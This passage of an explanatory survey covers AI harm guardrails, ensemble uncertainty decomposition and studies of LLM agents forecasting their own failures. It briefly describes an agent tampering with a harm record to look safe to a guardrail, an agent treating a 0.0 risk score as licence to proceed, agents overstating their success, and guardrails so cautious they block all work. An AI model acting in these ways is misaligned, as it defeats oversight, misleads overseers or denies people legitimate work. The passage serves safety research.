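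Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories, exactly one of which is correct. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the other estimates could outweigh the correct one. Relying on whoever predicts the most harm guarantees that the committee never underestimates the danger, but it lets any member block an action, however implausible their theory. The researchers therefore consult only the theories that remain plausible given the data.

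The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it with Bayes' theorem. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays in the plausible set S if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over T in S of P(harm | T)

Both sides also depend on the proposed action and the data so far. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds for every action at every time, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because the data come from the true theory, so the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior probability is at most δ.

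The proof assumes that the true theory is on the guardrail's list and has a prior probability above zero. The list may be infinite, as long as the theories can be numbered. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm and enough computing power to work out the probabilities. The observations don't have to be independent, which is useful because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result, that with enough data the guardrail can rely on the single theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. They don't give a general formula for how much data is enough.

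In the migration script example, the method's response to ignorance depends on the choice of α. Suppose the guardrail blocks actions with more than a 5% risk. In case R, the only theory gives a 1% chance of corruption, so the guardrail allows the script. In case I, the theory that the script is incompatible has a probability of 1%. If α is 1% or less, this theory stays in the set, the bound on the risk is 100%, and the guardrail blocks the script. If α is 2%, the theory drops out, the bound is 0%, and the guardrail allows the script.

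Guaranteeing 95% confidence even if the script is incompatible would require α to be below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. With more theories, the true one usually has a much smaller prior probability, so α must be smaller too.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game, a type of problem known as a bandit because it resembles a row of slot machines. The agent had ten possible actions, each described by ten features that were either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features earned rewards. The average reward for an action was the number of features it shared with the list, and chance added noise to each reward. To create a conflict between reward and safety, the researchers made the bandit explode, ending the game, whenever a reward was unusually high. Otherwise the game lasted up to 25 steps.

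The agent started by considering all 1,024 possible hidden lists equally likely. The researchers ran 10,000 games for several limits on risk and compared four kinds of guardrail. One used the mean risk over the possible lists, and another used the true list, which was hidden from the agent. The other two used the bounds.

With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the guardrail that used the mean risk, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. A 95% guarantee with 1,024 equally likely lists would require α below about 0.00005, which is so close to 0 that the agent could hardly act.

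A limit of 10% risk at each step was too loose. Even the cheating guardrail, which had access to the truth, allowed many explosions under that limit. An agent that took a 10% risk at all 25 steps would have a 93% chance of an explosion.

The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the worst plausible theory to the mean risk. But the setup favored the mean, because the researchers drew the hidden list from exactly the distribution that the agent assumed, so the agent's averages were right over many games. The argument for extra caution is stronger when the prior may be badly wrong, which the experiment did not test.

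Bengio and colleagues give one example where averaging could be risky because two theories fit the data equally well. One might predict whether harm occurs, and the other whether the system records it. No amount of data can distinguish them while the recording works properly. An agent could then tamper with the record and appear harmless to a guardrail that had settled on the second theory. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories in its set, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

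### Later proposals

Later versions of the project rely less on the single worst theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would predict the effects of actions without pursuing goals of its own. It would keep many competing explanations of the data, because a system that settles on one may be confidently wrong about harm. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how such a predictor could check a software patch. The predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the vulnerability, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness, and other software would compare those estimates with preset limits.

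*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal argument for this design. Its guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it abstains, and withholds the answer if releasing it raises the odds by more than a set factor. Both figures are averages over the theories, so the guardrail works with mean risk and would treat a single run in case R the same as one in case I.

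The 2026 paper still uses the word "caution", but in a different sense. A predictor is "epistemically cautious" if it is seldom much more confident than the data justify. For example, it should rarely put a risk below 1% when correct Bayesian reasoning from the same data puts it above 2%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that such overconfidence becomes rare with enough computation, if the predictor's estimates approach the Bayesian ones. Their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to reveal a hazard. The safety guarantee excludes honest mistakes caused by missing data, so it does not cover the kind of ignorance in case I.

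Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build caution into the agent's expectations. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a large negative reward, −L. After a long period of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, by its own estimate, a great deal to lose. Whenever its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor, which could be a person or a trusted AI system. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger the handover.

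Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, with a large enough L, the agent will never be the first to cause a catastrophe that a sufficiently short computer program could recognize. Each extra bit of program length doubles the L required. Apart from the handovers, the agent maximizes expected reward under a single prior, so its caution doesn't require a worst-case rule. But designers still have to choose L, much as they have to choose α for the 2024 guardrail.

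A guardrail's estimate can also do harm if the agent misreads it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. The agent consulted a predictor, which returned a risk score of 0.0. It took this as confirmation that it had met all the procedural conditions and went ahead with the action it had already chosen. A score of zero could reflect good evidence of safety or a failure to detect a danger.

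### When a plausible theory rules out every action

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem for the 2024 guardrail. A simple theory can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Suppose one plausible theory implies that any change to a certain database will corrupt it. The guardrail then blocks every migration script, so the agent never changes the database and may never get the evidence that would refute the theory. In the bandit experiment, the game ended when the guardrail rejected all ten actions.

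What an agent loses by refusing depends on the stakes. In the sandbox example, running the script untested had an expected value of −5 if corruption meant a loss of 1,000, but 4 if it meant a loss of 100. A guardrail that refuses every migration therefore avoids an expected loss in the first case but gives up an expected gain of 4 per database in the second. Expected utility accounts for both cases without a penalty for ignorance.

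A mentor can reduce the performance lost to caution by demonstrating that some actions are safe. Ebtekar and Cohen show that their agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. They also prove that the expected number of safety handovers over the agent's lifetime is finite, although their upper bound on that number rises with L. But the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve a valuable result that requires abilities no mentor has.

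Comparing each action with abstaining, as the 2026 guardrail does, avoids one kind of paralysis, because a theory that predicts disaster whatever the agent does no longer counts against acting. But the comparison can also hide a real difference in risk. Suppose the risk of harm is 1% if the agent acts and 0.1% if it abstains, so acting multiplies the odds of harm by about ten. If the agent then gives a 5% probability to a theory on which harm is certain either way, the risks become about 6% and 5.1%, and acting multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. A guardrail that blocks any action that at least doubles the odds would stop the agent in the first case but not in the second.

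## Separating the two with model ensembles

A guardrail that averages over theories, or picks the worst plausible one, needs a set of theories to work with. Machine-learning researchers often get a rough substitute by training several models for the same task. The models in a deep ensemble share a design and training data, but each starts training from different random settings. Their predictions tend to agree where the data determine the answer and differ where the data leave it open, so researchers treat disagreement as a sign of ignorance. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation, trains one network and makes repeated predictions with random parts of it switched off.

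An ensemble works much like the nuclear engineers' nested simulation. Picking a member corresponds to the outer loop, and drawing an outcome from its prediction corresponds to the inner loop. The weld study split the variance of its results between the two loops, while machine-learning researchers more often split entropy.

### The entropy formula

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For an event with probability p, its value in bits is

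H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. Suppose an ensemble has M members, each giving its own probability pₘ, and their average is p̄. Since p̄ is an average over members, the entropy of the averaged prediction is too:

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ [pₘ log₂ p̄ + (1 − pₘ) log₂(1 − p̄)]

Adding and subtracting each member's own entropy splits this into two parts:

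H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σ D(pₘ, p̄)

D(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when a member's prediction matches the average and grows as the two move apart. The members' average entropy is the uncertainty expected to remain after learning which member is right, so researchers read it as randomness. The average of D, called the mutual information, is the amount by which learning which member is right is expected to reduce uncertainty about the outcome, so researchers read it as ignorance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* traces this reading to work by Yarin Gal and colleagues in 2016 and 2017.

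| Members' estimates of the chance of harm | Total (bits) | Randomness term | Ignorance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90%, 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Case R: every member gives 1% | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Case I: one member in 100 gives 100%, the rest give 0% | 0.081 | 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 3.7% | 0.081 | 0.066 | 0.015 |

The formula classifies case R and case I correctly, but it can miss ignorance when the two members both give 50%. They might have learned from thousands of examples that the outcome is a toss-up, or they might have learned nothing and defaulted to 50%. The ignorance term is 0 either way, because the formula detects ignorance only when ignorance makes the members disagree.

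### Disagreement about a rare harm

In the last row of the table, the average risk is 1%, as in the migration example, but one member's estimate is 37 times as high as the others'. Most people would want to know why. Yet the ignorance term is only 0.015 bits, about one thirty-fifth of its value for the members that give 90% and 10%. The term has to be small here because it can't exceed the total uncertainty, which is 0.081 bits for a 1% event. If a developer asked for human review only when the term passed 0.1 bits, a harm with a mean risk of 1% would never be reviewed, however much the members disagreed.

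A small ensemble may also have no dissenting member. If each member were a random draw from the beliefs in case I, only about 5% of five-member ensembles would include one that predicts corruption. In the other 95%, all five members would agree that the script is safe.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, propose giving each possible outcome a score of its own. For an outcome k, let μₖ be the average probability that the members give it. The score is

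Cₖ = Var(pₖ) / 2μₖ

The variance of a probability with mean μₖ can't exceed μₖ(1 − μₖ), so it is always small for a rare outcome. Dividing by μₖ compensates for this. The division comes from approximating the entropy near the average prediction with a quadratic curve, which bends more sharply when μₖ is small. The sum of the scores over the outcomes approximates the mutual information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

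For the four members above, the score is about 0.012 for harm and 0.0001 for no harm, so the method attributes nearly all the ignorance to the rare outcome. In case I the score for harm is 0.495, close to its upper limit of 0.5, which reflects the much more extreme disagreement there. But the score is this high because the method no longer approximates the mutual information in case I, where the two scores add up to 0.5 nats, about nine times the true value.

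Toure and Stephens provide a check for this problem, based on how lopsided the members' estimates are. They treat the approximation as unreliable when the check gives a value above 0.3. It gives 0.6 for the four members and about 33 for case I. For such inputs they recommend another score, which rises when probability shifts between safe and dangerous outcomes from one member to another.

They tested the main method on nearly 40,000 photographs of the retina, where the dangerous error is mistaking a serious eye disease for a mild one. One network made 30 predictions for each test photograph, with slightly different weights each time, and the system deferred the photographs with the highest scores instead of grading them. Scoring only the dangerous grades reduced the risk on the remaining photographs by 34.7% compared with mutual information, summarized over all deferral rates. A harm that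 occurs in at most 1% of runs would be a harder test.

### Torn between two hypotheses

Kirchhof and colleagues' learner has narrowed a probability down to either 0 or 1. If the learner thinks the two equally likely, the average prediction is 0.5 and each hypothesis has an entropy of 0, so the ignorance term is 1 bit, its maximum. A second learner has ruled out nothing and considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average prediction is still 0.5, but the possible rates have an average entropy of 0.72 bits, which leaves only 0.28 bits for ignorance. The formula therefore rates the first learner as more than three times as ignorant as the second, even though the first has eliminated all but two hypotheses.

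In 2023, Lisa Wimmer and colleagues proposed axioms that reverse this ranking because they tie ignorance to how many hypotheses are left. Kirchhof and colleagues describe both positions as well grounded and cite a public debate between their supporters.

The two sides seem to measure different things. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the next outcome is expected to reveal about which hypothesis is right. The torn learner would learn everything from one run. The learner who has ruled out nothing would still be very unsure of the failure rate after one run, and might need hundreds to estimate it precisely. The formula therefore makes sense as a measure of how much a learner would gain from one more run, but not of how much is left to learn.

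Experiments in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* fit this interpretation. They used models simple enough to update exactly by Bayes' theorem, trained on between 1 and 1,000 observations. With little data, mutual information was often a poor estimate of how far the model's uncertainty would eventually fall. It was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. That may be why it works well for choosing which examples to label next, a task on which it beat total entropy.

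The randomness term has a related weakness. Kirchhof and colleagues quote Hüllermeier's observation that someone who is ignorant about an outcome is also ignorant about how random it is. The learner who has ruled out nothing gets a randomness term of 0.72 bits, even if the script never fails and so has no randomness.

### Tests on images

Even if researchers agreed on what the two terms mean, the terms might not separate the two kinds of uncertainty in real networks. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) was the first large test of this. They reimplemented 19 methods on common network designs, tested 18 of them on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) and repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten categories). Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles and dropout, produce a spread of predictions, so the entropy formula applies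 to them.

For each method, they calculated the rank correlation between the two terms, which is 1 when the images fall in the same order on both. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet and was at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10 for eleven of the twelve methods. Kirchhof and colleagues give the range as 0.8 to 0.999. An image with a high ignorance term nearly always had a high randomness term too, so the second term added little information. Splitting the total with the Bregman decomposition instead did no better.

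Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are relatively scarce in ImageNet's training data, so networks have had less chance to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part by comparing the networks' ignorance scores with how much human labelers disagreed about each image. They found a correlation of at most 0.45 and attributed the rest to the formulas.

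They also tested how well the ignorance scores detected images that the researchers had corrupted, for example with blur or noise, and how well the randomness scores predicted disagreement among human labelers. Almost every method had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the labelers' disagreement. Kirchhof and colleagues note that the randomness term detected unfamiliar images about as well as the ignorance term did.

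One pair of scores, however, was only weakly correlated. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation, and its correlation with the entropy of an ordinary network was 0.15. It was also the best method at spotting corrupted images, but it had an advantage because its training included corruptions of the kind and strength used in the test. With slightly stronger corruption, its lead disappeared.

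### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that a high correlation doesn't prove that the scores have failed. If the images a network knows least about are also the most ambiguous, two perfect scores would be correlated. They also prove that testing each score only on the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure is too lenient, because a score that measured total uncertainty would pass both tests. They propose instead changing one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed, and checking which scores change.

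To vary ignorance, the researchers trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data. With more data, the ignorance score should fall and the randomness score should stay level. To vary randomness, they shuffled the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training examples, which should raise the randomness score without changing the ignorance score. They used two sets of images, a table of wine measurements, and a set of brain recordings.

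None of the methods passed completely. On CIFAR-10, the randomness score rose as the training data increased, although it should have stayed the same. A deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet did best. Its ignorance score responded to the amount of data but barely responded to shuffled labels (a correlation of 0.015 with the errors they caused). Its randomness score responded to shuffled labels, as it should, but also had a correlation of 0.947 with the errors caused by a shortage of data.

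So a high ignorance score from this ensemble is good evidence of ignorance, but a high randomness score could reflect either randomness or ignorance. If the result carries over to agents, an agent that finds its risk is "mostly random" shouldn't conclude that asking someone is pointless. An agent about to run a script also needs an estimate for that particular script, but de Jong and colleagues measured averages over whole datasets and warn that a score could pass their test and still mislead about a single input.

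They also found that pretraining makes separation worse. They adapted three copies of one ImageNet-pretrained network to CIFAR-10. The copies hardly disagreed, so the ignorance scores were tiny and the two kinds of uncertainty were barely separated. Toure and Stephens found a similar problem with pretrained networks. Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks for ImageNet, which might explain part of their result, but not all of it. According to de Jong and colleagues, Mucsányi's group trained its CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, and the correlations there were just as high.

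A falling correlation can mislead too. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between the two scores reached 0.91 for one model, but it fell as the researchers removed the samples with the highest total uncertainty. They took this as a sign that the models had learned to tell randomness from ignorance. But both scores are high in those samples, and removing such samples would lower the correlation between almost any two scores.

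### Extra information in the training data

Ordinary training data may not contain enough information to separate randomness from ignorance. A network usually sees only one outcome for each input. If a script failed once on a particular database, the failure could be due to bad luck or to the script being incompatible with that database.

*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) avoids this problem by training a model to predict two independent outcomes for each input. If the model's probabilities were correct, giving it the first outcome would not change its prediction of the second, so any dependence between the two predictions must come from ignorance. On artificial data, the dependence was large only for inputs outside the training range, and adding noise to the data did not affect it. The same kind of model trained on single outcomes could not distinguish randomness from ignorance.

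Pairs of runs help in the migration script example because two runs are a hundred times as likely to both fail in case I as in case R. An agent's developers can collect these pairs by running each task twice on fresh copies. Researchers who study hospital patients or wildfires can't do this. But for a rare harm, the developers would need many pairs before they saw a single failure.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux et al., 2026) uses human disagreement as the extra information. The system reads a restaurant review, estimates whether it praises the food, service, ambiance and noise level, and uses these estimates to predict the overall sentiment. Five small networks that share a frozen language model each make the estimates. The system uses the spread between the five as its measure of ignorance, and the lowest and highest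 estimates form a range of probabilities called a credal set. A separate network learns to predict how often human annotators could not tell what the reviewer thought, and the system uses this prediction as its measure of randomness.

The randomness score had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown". The best rival method reached 0.356. The two scores also picked out different reviews. The system was right 56.6% of the time when the five networks disagreed about a clear review, and 85.7% of the time when they agreed about an ambiguous one.

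The separation is better here than in the image benchmarks, but most of it comes from the annotators' labels. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the separate network, the correlation with human disagreement fell to 0.356. A version that learned to estimate its own noise without those labels reached 0.523. The ignorance score correlated only weakly with errors, at about 0.29.

This result suggests that a model can learn to recognize randomness if people first label the random examples. But disagreement between annotators is an imperfect label for randomness, since it may arise because one of them knows more about restaurants. For an agent, the share of repeated runs that fail would be a more direct label.

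### Starting from the decision

The entropy formula also ignores how the answer will be used. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action and shows that familiar measures are special cases. The definition gives the variance when the task is to predict a number and the loss is the squared error, and it gives entropy when the task is to report probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. An agent deciding whether to run a script faces neither of these losses.

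In the sandbox example, running the script was worth 5 and a corruption subtracted 1,000, so the agent should run it only if the risk is below 0.5%. The value of finding out which member of an ensemble is right can then be compared with the ignorance term:

| Members' estimates | Ignorance term (bits) | Value of learning which member is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 3.7% | 0.015 | 3 |
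| Case I | 0.081 | 4.95 |
| Case R | 0 | 0 |

When the members give 90% and 10%, the agent should leave the database alone whichever is right, so learning more is worthless. With the four members, the agent should not run the script at the average risk of 1% either. But there is a 75% chance of learning that the risk is really 0.1%, and running the script would then be worth 4, so the information is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3. A developer who used the entropy formula to choose which risks to investigate would start with the database case, where investigation is useless.

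This approach requires a researcher to specify a loss, a method of learning and where new data will come from. Without all three, the amount of reducible uncertainty is not well defined. In practice nobody has unlimited data or knows exactly what new data will look like, so the paper recommends estimating how much a limited amount of data would help. Those estimates still depend on the model's predictions of what the data will show.

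Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, use losses to explain why there are so many competing measures. They imagine drawing outcomes from a model's own predictions and scoring the true probabilities against them. Averaged over the members of an ensemble, the expected loss splits into three parts:

expected loss = bias + variance + entropy

With the logarithmic loss, the variance part is exactly the mutual information and the entropy part is the members' average entropy. Other losses give other measures that researchers had proposed separately, so on this account the rival measures don't contradict each other. Someone still has to choose the loss, and for an agent the natural choice is the harm its action could do.

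The bias is the distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the truth, and the entropy formula has no counterpart for it. Suppose all four members put the risk at 0.1% and the true risk is 3.7%. The ignorance term is 0, while the bias is about 0.048 bits, three times what the ignorance term was when one member had the right answer. Alamri and colleagues note that nobody can calculate the bias from the models alone, because it depends on the truth.

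### Why language models are harder

Bias that all members share is a particular problem for language models. Developers can't easily train ten large models from scratch, so most of them use a single model. An ensemble of one always has an ignorance term of 0, so the formula counts all of the model's uncertainty as randomness.

Asking the same model many times does not separate randomness from ignorance. Repeated answers with different seeds show how that model spreads its probability over possible answers, which is the prediction of one ensemble member. They don't show what another model might have learned from the same data. If a model has learned the wrong date convention, it may give the same wrong answer a hundred times.

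Building an ensemble takes less compute if one pretrained model is fitted with several small add-ons, usually trained with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Mukherjee and colleagues built their five networks this way. The members share nearly all their weights, so they are likely to make mostly the same mistakes, as de Jong and colleagues' pretrained image networks seem to have done. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave all the add-ons the same settings, the ignorance score's correlation with errors fell from 0.287 to about 0.2. Using models from different developers should help more than varying the settings, but even these models are trained on overlapping text.

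Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, sort the available methods into four families:

| Family | What varies | Access needed | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | The weights of one model | Model internals | Medium to high |
| Ensemble | Separately trained models or add-ons, sometimes prompts | Model internals | Mostly high |
| Consensus | Repeated answers, sometimes to reworded questions | Often only the answers | Low to medium |
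| Single-pass | Nothing | Model internals | Low, unless the method needs training |

They compared 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia questions, school mathematics and short programming tasks. The ranking of the methods changed with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering. Two consensus methods, Deg and EigV, did best overall. Both collect several answers to a question and measure how similar each pair is in meaning. Deg gives high uncertainty when the typical answer resembles few of the others, and EigV roughly counts the distinct meanings.

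These methods need no access to the model's internals, so they are practical for anyone using another company's model. But they don't separate randomness from ignorance. Scattered answers might mean that the question has several good answers or that the model is guessing, and identical answers might all repeat one mistake. Ou and colleagues classify what Deg and EigV measure as uncertainty from decoding, the step in which the model draws its words at random. They also found that larger models had lower uncertainty scores. Lower scores are an improvement only to the extent that the larger models are also right more often.

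### Varying the question

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and vary what it knows about the task. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* applies the entropy formula to possible clarifications of a request. If Y is the answer, x the request and C a clarification, the reducible part is

I(Y; C) = H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, C)]

The model answers the request once for each clarification a user might give. If the answers differ greatly, asking the user is worthwhile. In case I, the agent could estimate the risk once assuming the live database stores the day first and once assuming it stores the month first. If corruption is certain with one format and impossible with the other, the formula attributes all 0.081 bits to the missing fact. The same calculation works for different wordings of a prompt.

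Hou and colleagues had already used this difference in entropy in 2024 to detect ambiguous questions, and it worked better than total uncertainty. They called it aleatoric because the ambiguity is in the question rather than the model, while the later paper calls it epistemic because the user can remove the ambiguity by answering a clarifying question. Both papers recommend asking the user, so the disagreement over the label doesn't change what an agent should do.

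The method is limited by the clarifications the model can think of. If the database uses a third date format that the model never considers, the calculation may show no uncertainty about it. Nuclear risk assessment has the same completeness problem, and drawing more samples from the same model may not solve it.

### From single answers to agents

Researchers developed nearly all of these methods for single questions and answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain that the methods don't transfer easily to agents that take many steps, because each step builds on the agent's earlier output and an early mistake affects the later ones. They found that errors at different steps were correlated in runs of up to 50 steps with four models.

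Good estimates for the steps therefore don't by themselves give a good estimate for the run. Multiplying the step estimates together assumes that the steps fail independently, which is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two copies of one agent. Asking the agent directly for its confidence takes less compute than the other substitutes, but in Lin and colleagues' experiments it did not consistently beat a simple baseline.

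Lin and colleagues also stress that some of an agent's uncertainty comes from its tools and surroundings and cannot be measured by examining the model. For example, the date format of one company's live database is probably not in any model's training data. Ten independently trained models might disagree about the format, which would at least warn of the uncertainty, but comparing their answers could not establish which format is correct.

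## How AI agents predict their own failures and respond

The easiest way to estimate an agent's chance of failure is to ask the agent. Researchers have compared many such forecasts with the results, mostly on programming tasks and simulated household chores. Almost all the agents overestimated how often they would succeed.

### Forecasts before, during and after a task

Kaddour and colleagues tested agents based on three models on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Other agents based on the same models estimated the chance of success on each task. Before the run, the forecasting agent could read the task and the existing code but couldn't execute anything. During the run, it saw part of what had been done so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change) and was told either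 to judge whether the patch was correct or to look for bugs first.

| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The agents were also poor at telling successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.64 before the task and 0.51 to 0.58 after it. All three models did slightly worse after seeing the patch, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer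 estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Claude's confidence fell partway through 97% of runs, but the drop was little help in predicting which runs would fail. The average drop was slightly larger in runs that succeeded (46 percentage points) than in runs that failed (38 points).

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so rescaling its original estimates with a simple formula worked better. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches, which suggests that the search found real problems, but this difference could be due to chance.

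In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the task on whether they would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. An ensemble of these models would therefore have shown little disagreement about success while being mostly wrong.

### Betting on success

Overconfidence does the most harm when an agent acts on it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to solve short Python problems. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if it solved the problem and lost a dollar if it didn't. The researchers chose the problems so that each model could solve about half of them. A model would therefore earn nothing on average if it accepted every contract or declined them all, while a model that knew exactly which problems it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per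 contract.

After 512 such series, the researchers fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The choices were roughly consistent with maximizing expected utility given the model's own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. A model that estimates a 70% chance of success values the contract at 0.7 − 0.3, or 40 cents, when it is really worth nothing. For these models, better estimates would have improved decisions without changing the decision rule.

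Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become choosier without getting better at ranking the problems. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit.

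In another experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell. The two studies used different models and different instructions, since Kaddour's team told the forecasting agent to look for signs of confusion. These results don't justify assuming that agents in general gain or lose confidence as they work.

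### Repeating the same task

If an agent gives itself an 80% chance of success and then fails, it may have been unlucky, or the task may have been one it could never do. Running the task many times helps to tell which. In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), three models attempted each of 189 command-line tasks 32 times, starting afresh each time. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. One model, GLM-5.2, is large, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device.

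The failures can be divided into those on tasks that the model never solved and those on tasks that it solved at least once:

| Model and benchmark | Runs that failed | On tasks never solved | On tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 27% | 8% | 19% |
| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 45% | 16% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 58% | 15% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78% | 44% | 35% |

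All figures are percentages of the model's runs on that benchmark. On TBLite, most failures were on tasks the model sometimes solved. On the harder benchmark, more than half of Qwen's failures were on tasks it did not solve in any of 32 attempts. A model that solves a task 5% of the time still has about a 19% chance of failing all 32 attempts.

Repeating a task also lets researchers check a forecast for that task alone. Before one task, Qwen and GLM both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 runs, or 81%, close to its forecast. Qwen failed every time, almost certainly because it was ignorant of a fixed limit on its ability. A single failed run could not have shown this. Averaged over each benchmark, the models' forecasts were too high by 13 to 41 percentage points, and GLM was the least overconfident.

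The variance formula from the weld experiment expresses the same division. If Y is 1 when a run succeeds and 0 when it fails, and p is the success rate on a given task, then

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The first term on the right measures differences between tasks, and the second measures variation between runs of the same task. For migrations of many databases with a 1% average failure rate, the first term accounts for all the variance in case I, and the second accounts for all of it in case R.

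### Training an agent to foresee failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) used the distinction between tasks and runs to test what an agent learns when developers train it to forecast its own success. The agent was based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and its main tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as putting a clean mug on a desk. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence, c, that the whole run would succeed.

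The training method has the agent attempt each task six times and reinforces behavior that scores above the group's average. Besides rewarding success, it rewarded accurate confidence at each step with a score of

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the expected score is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c equals p. With a true chance of 20%, an agent that says 20% expects a score of 0.84, and one that says 70% expects 0.59.

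Training reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. But much of this improvement came from the agent lowering its confidence on everything, from an average of 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed runs last longer than successful ones, so only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful runs, and an agent that said 6% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

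Ranking steps by confidence can mislead too. A rule that ranked early steps above late ones, regardless of what the agent did, had an AUROC of at least 0.83 on the trained agents' runs, while the agents' own confidence scored 0.80 or less. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found a similar problem on ALFWorld. There, 1 divided by the number of steps predicted failure better than the agent's combined confidence over all its steps, which had appeared to predict it well.

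Hathidara therefore concentrated on the first three steps, where position gives almost nothing away, and compared confidence in several ways:

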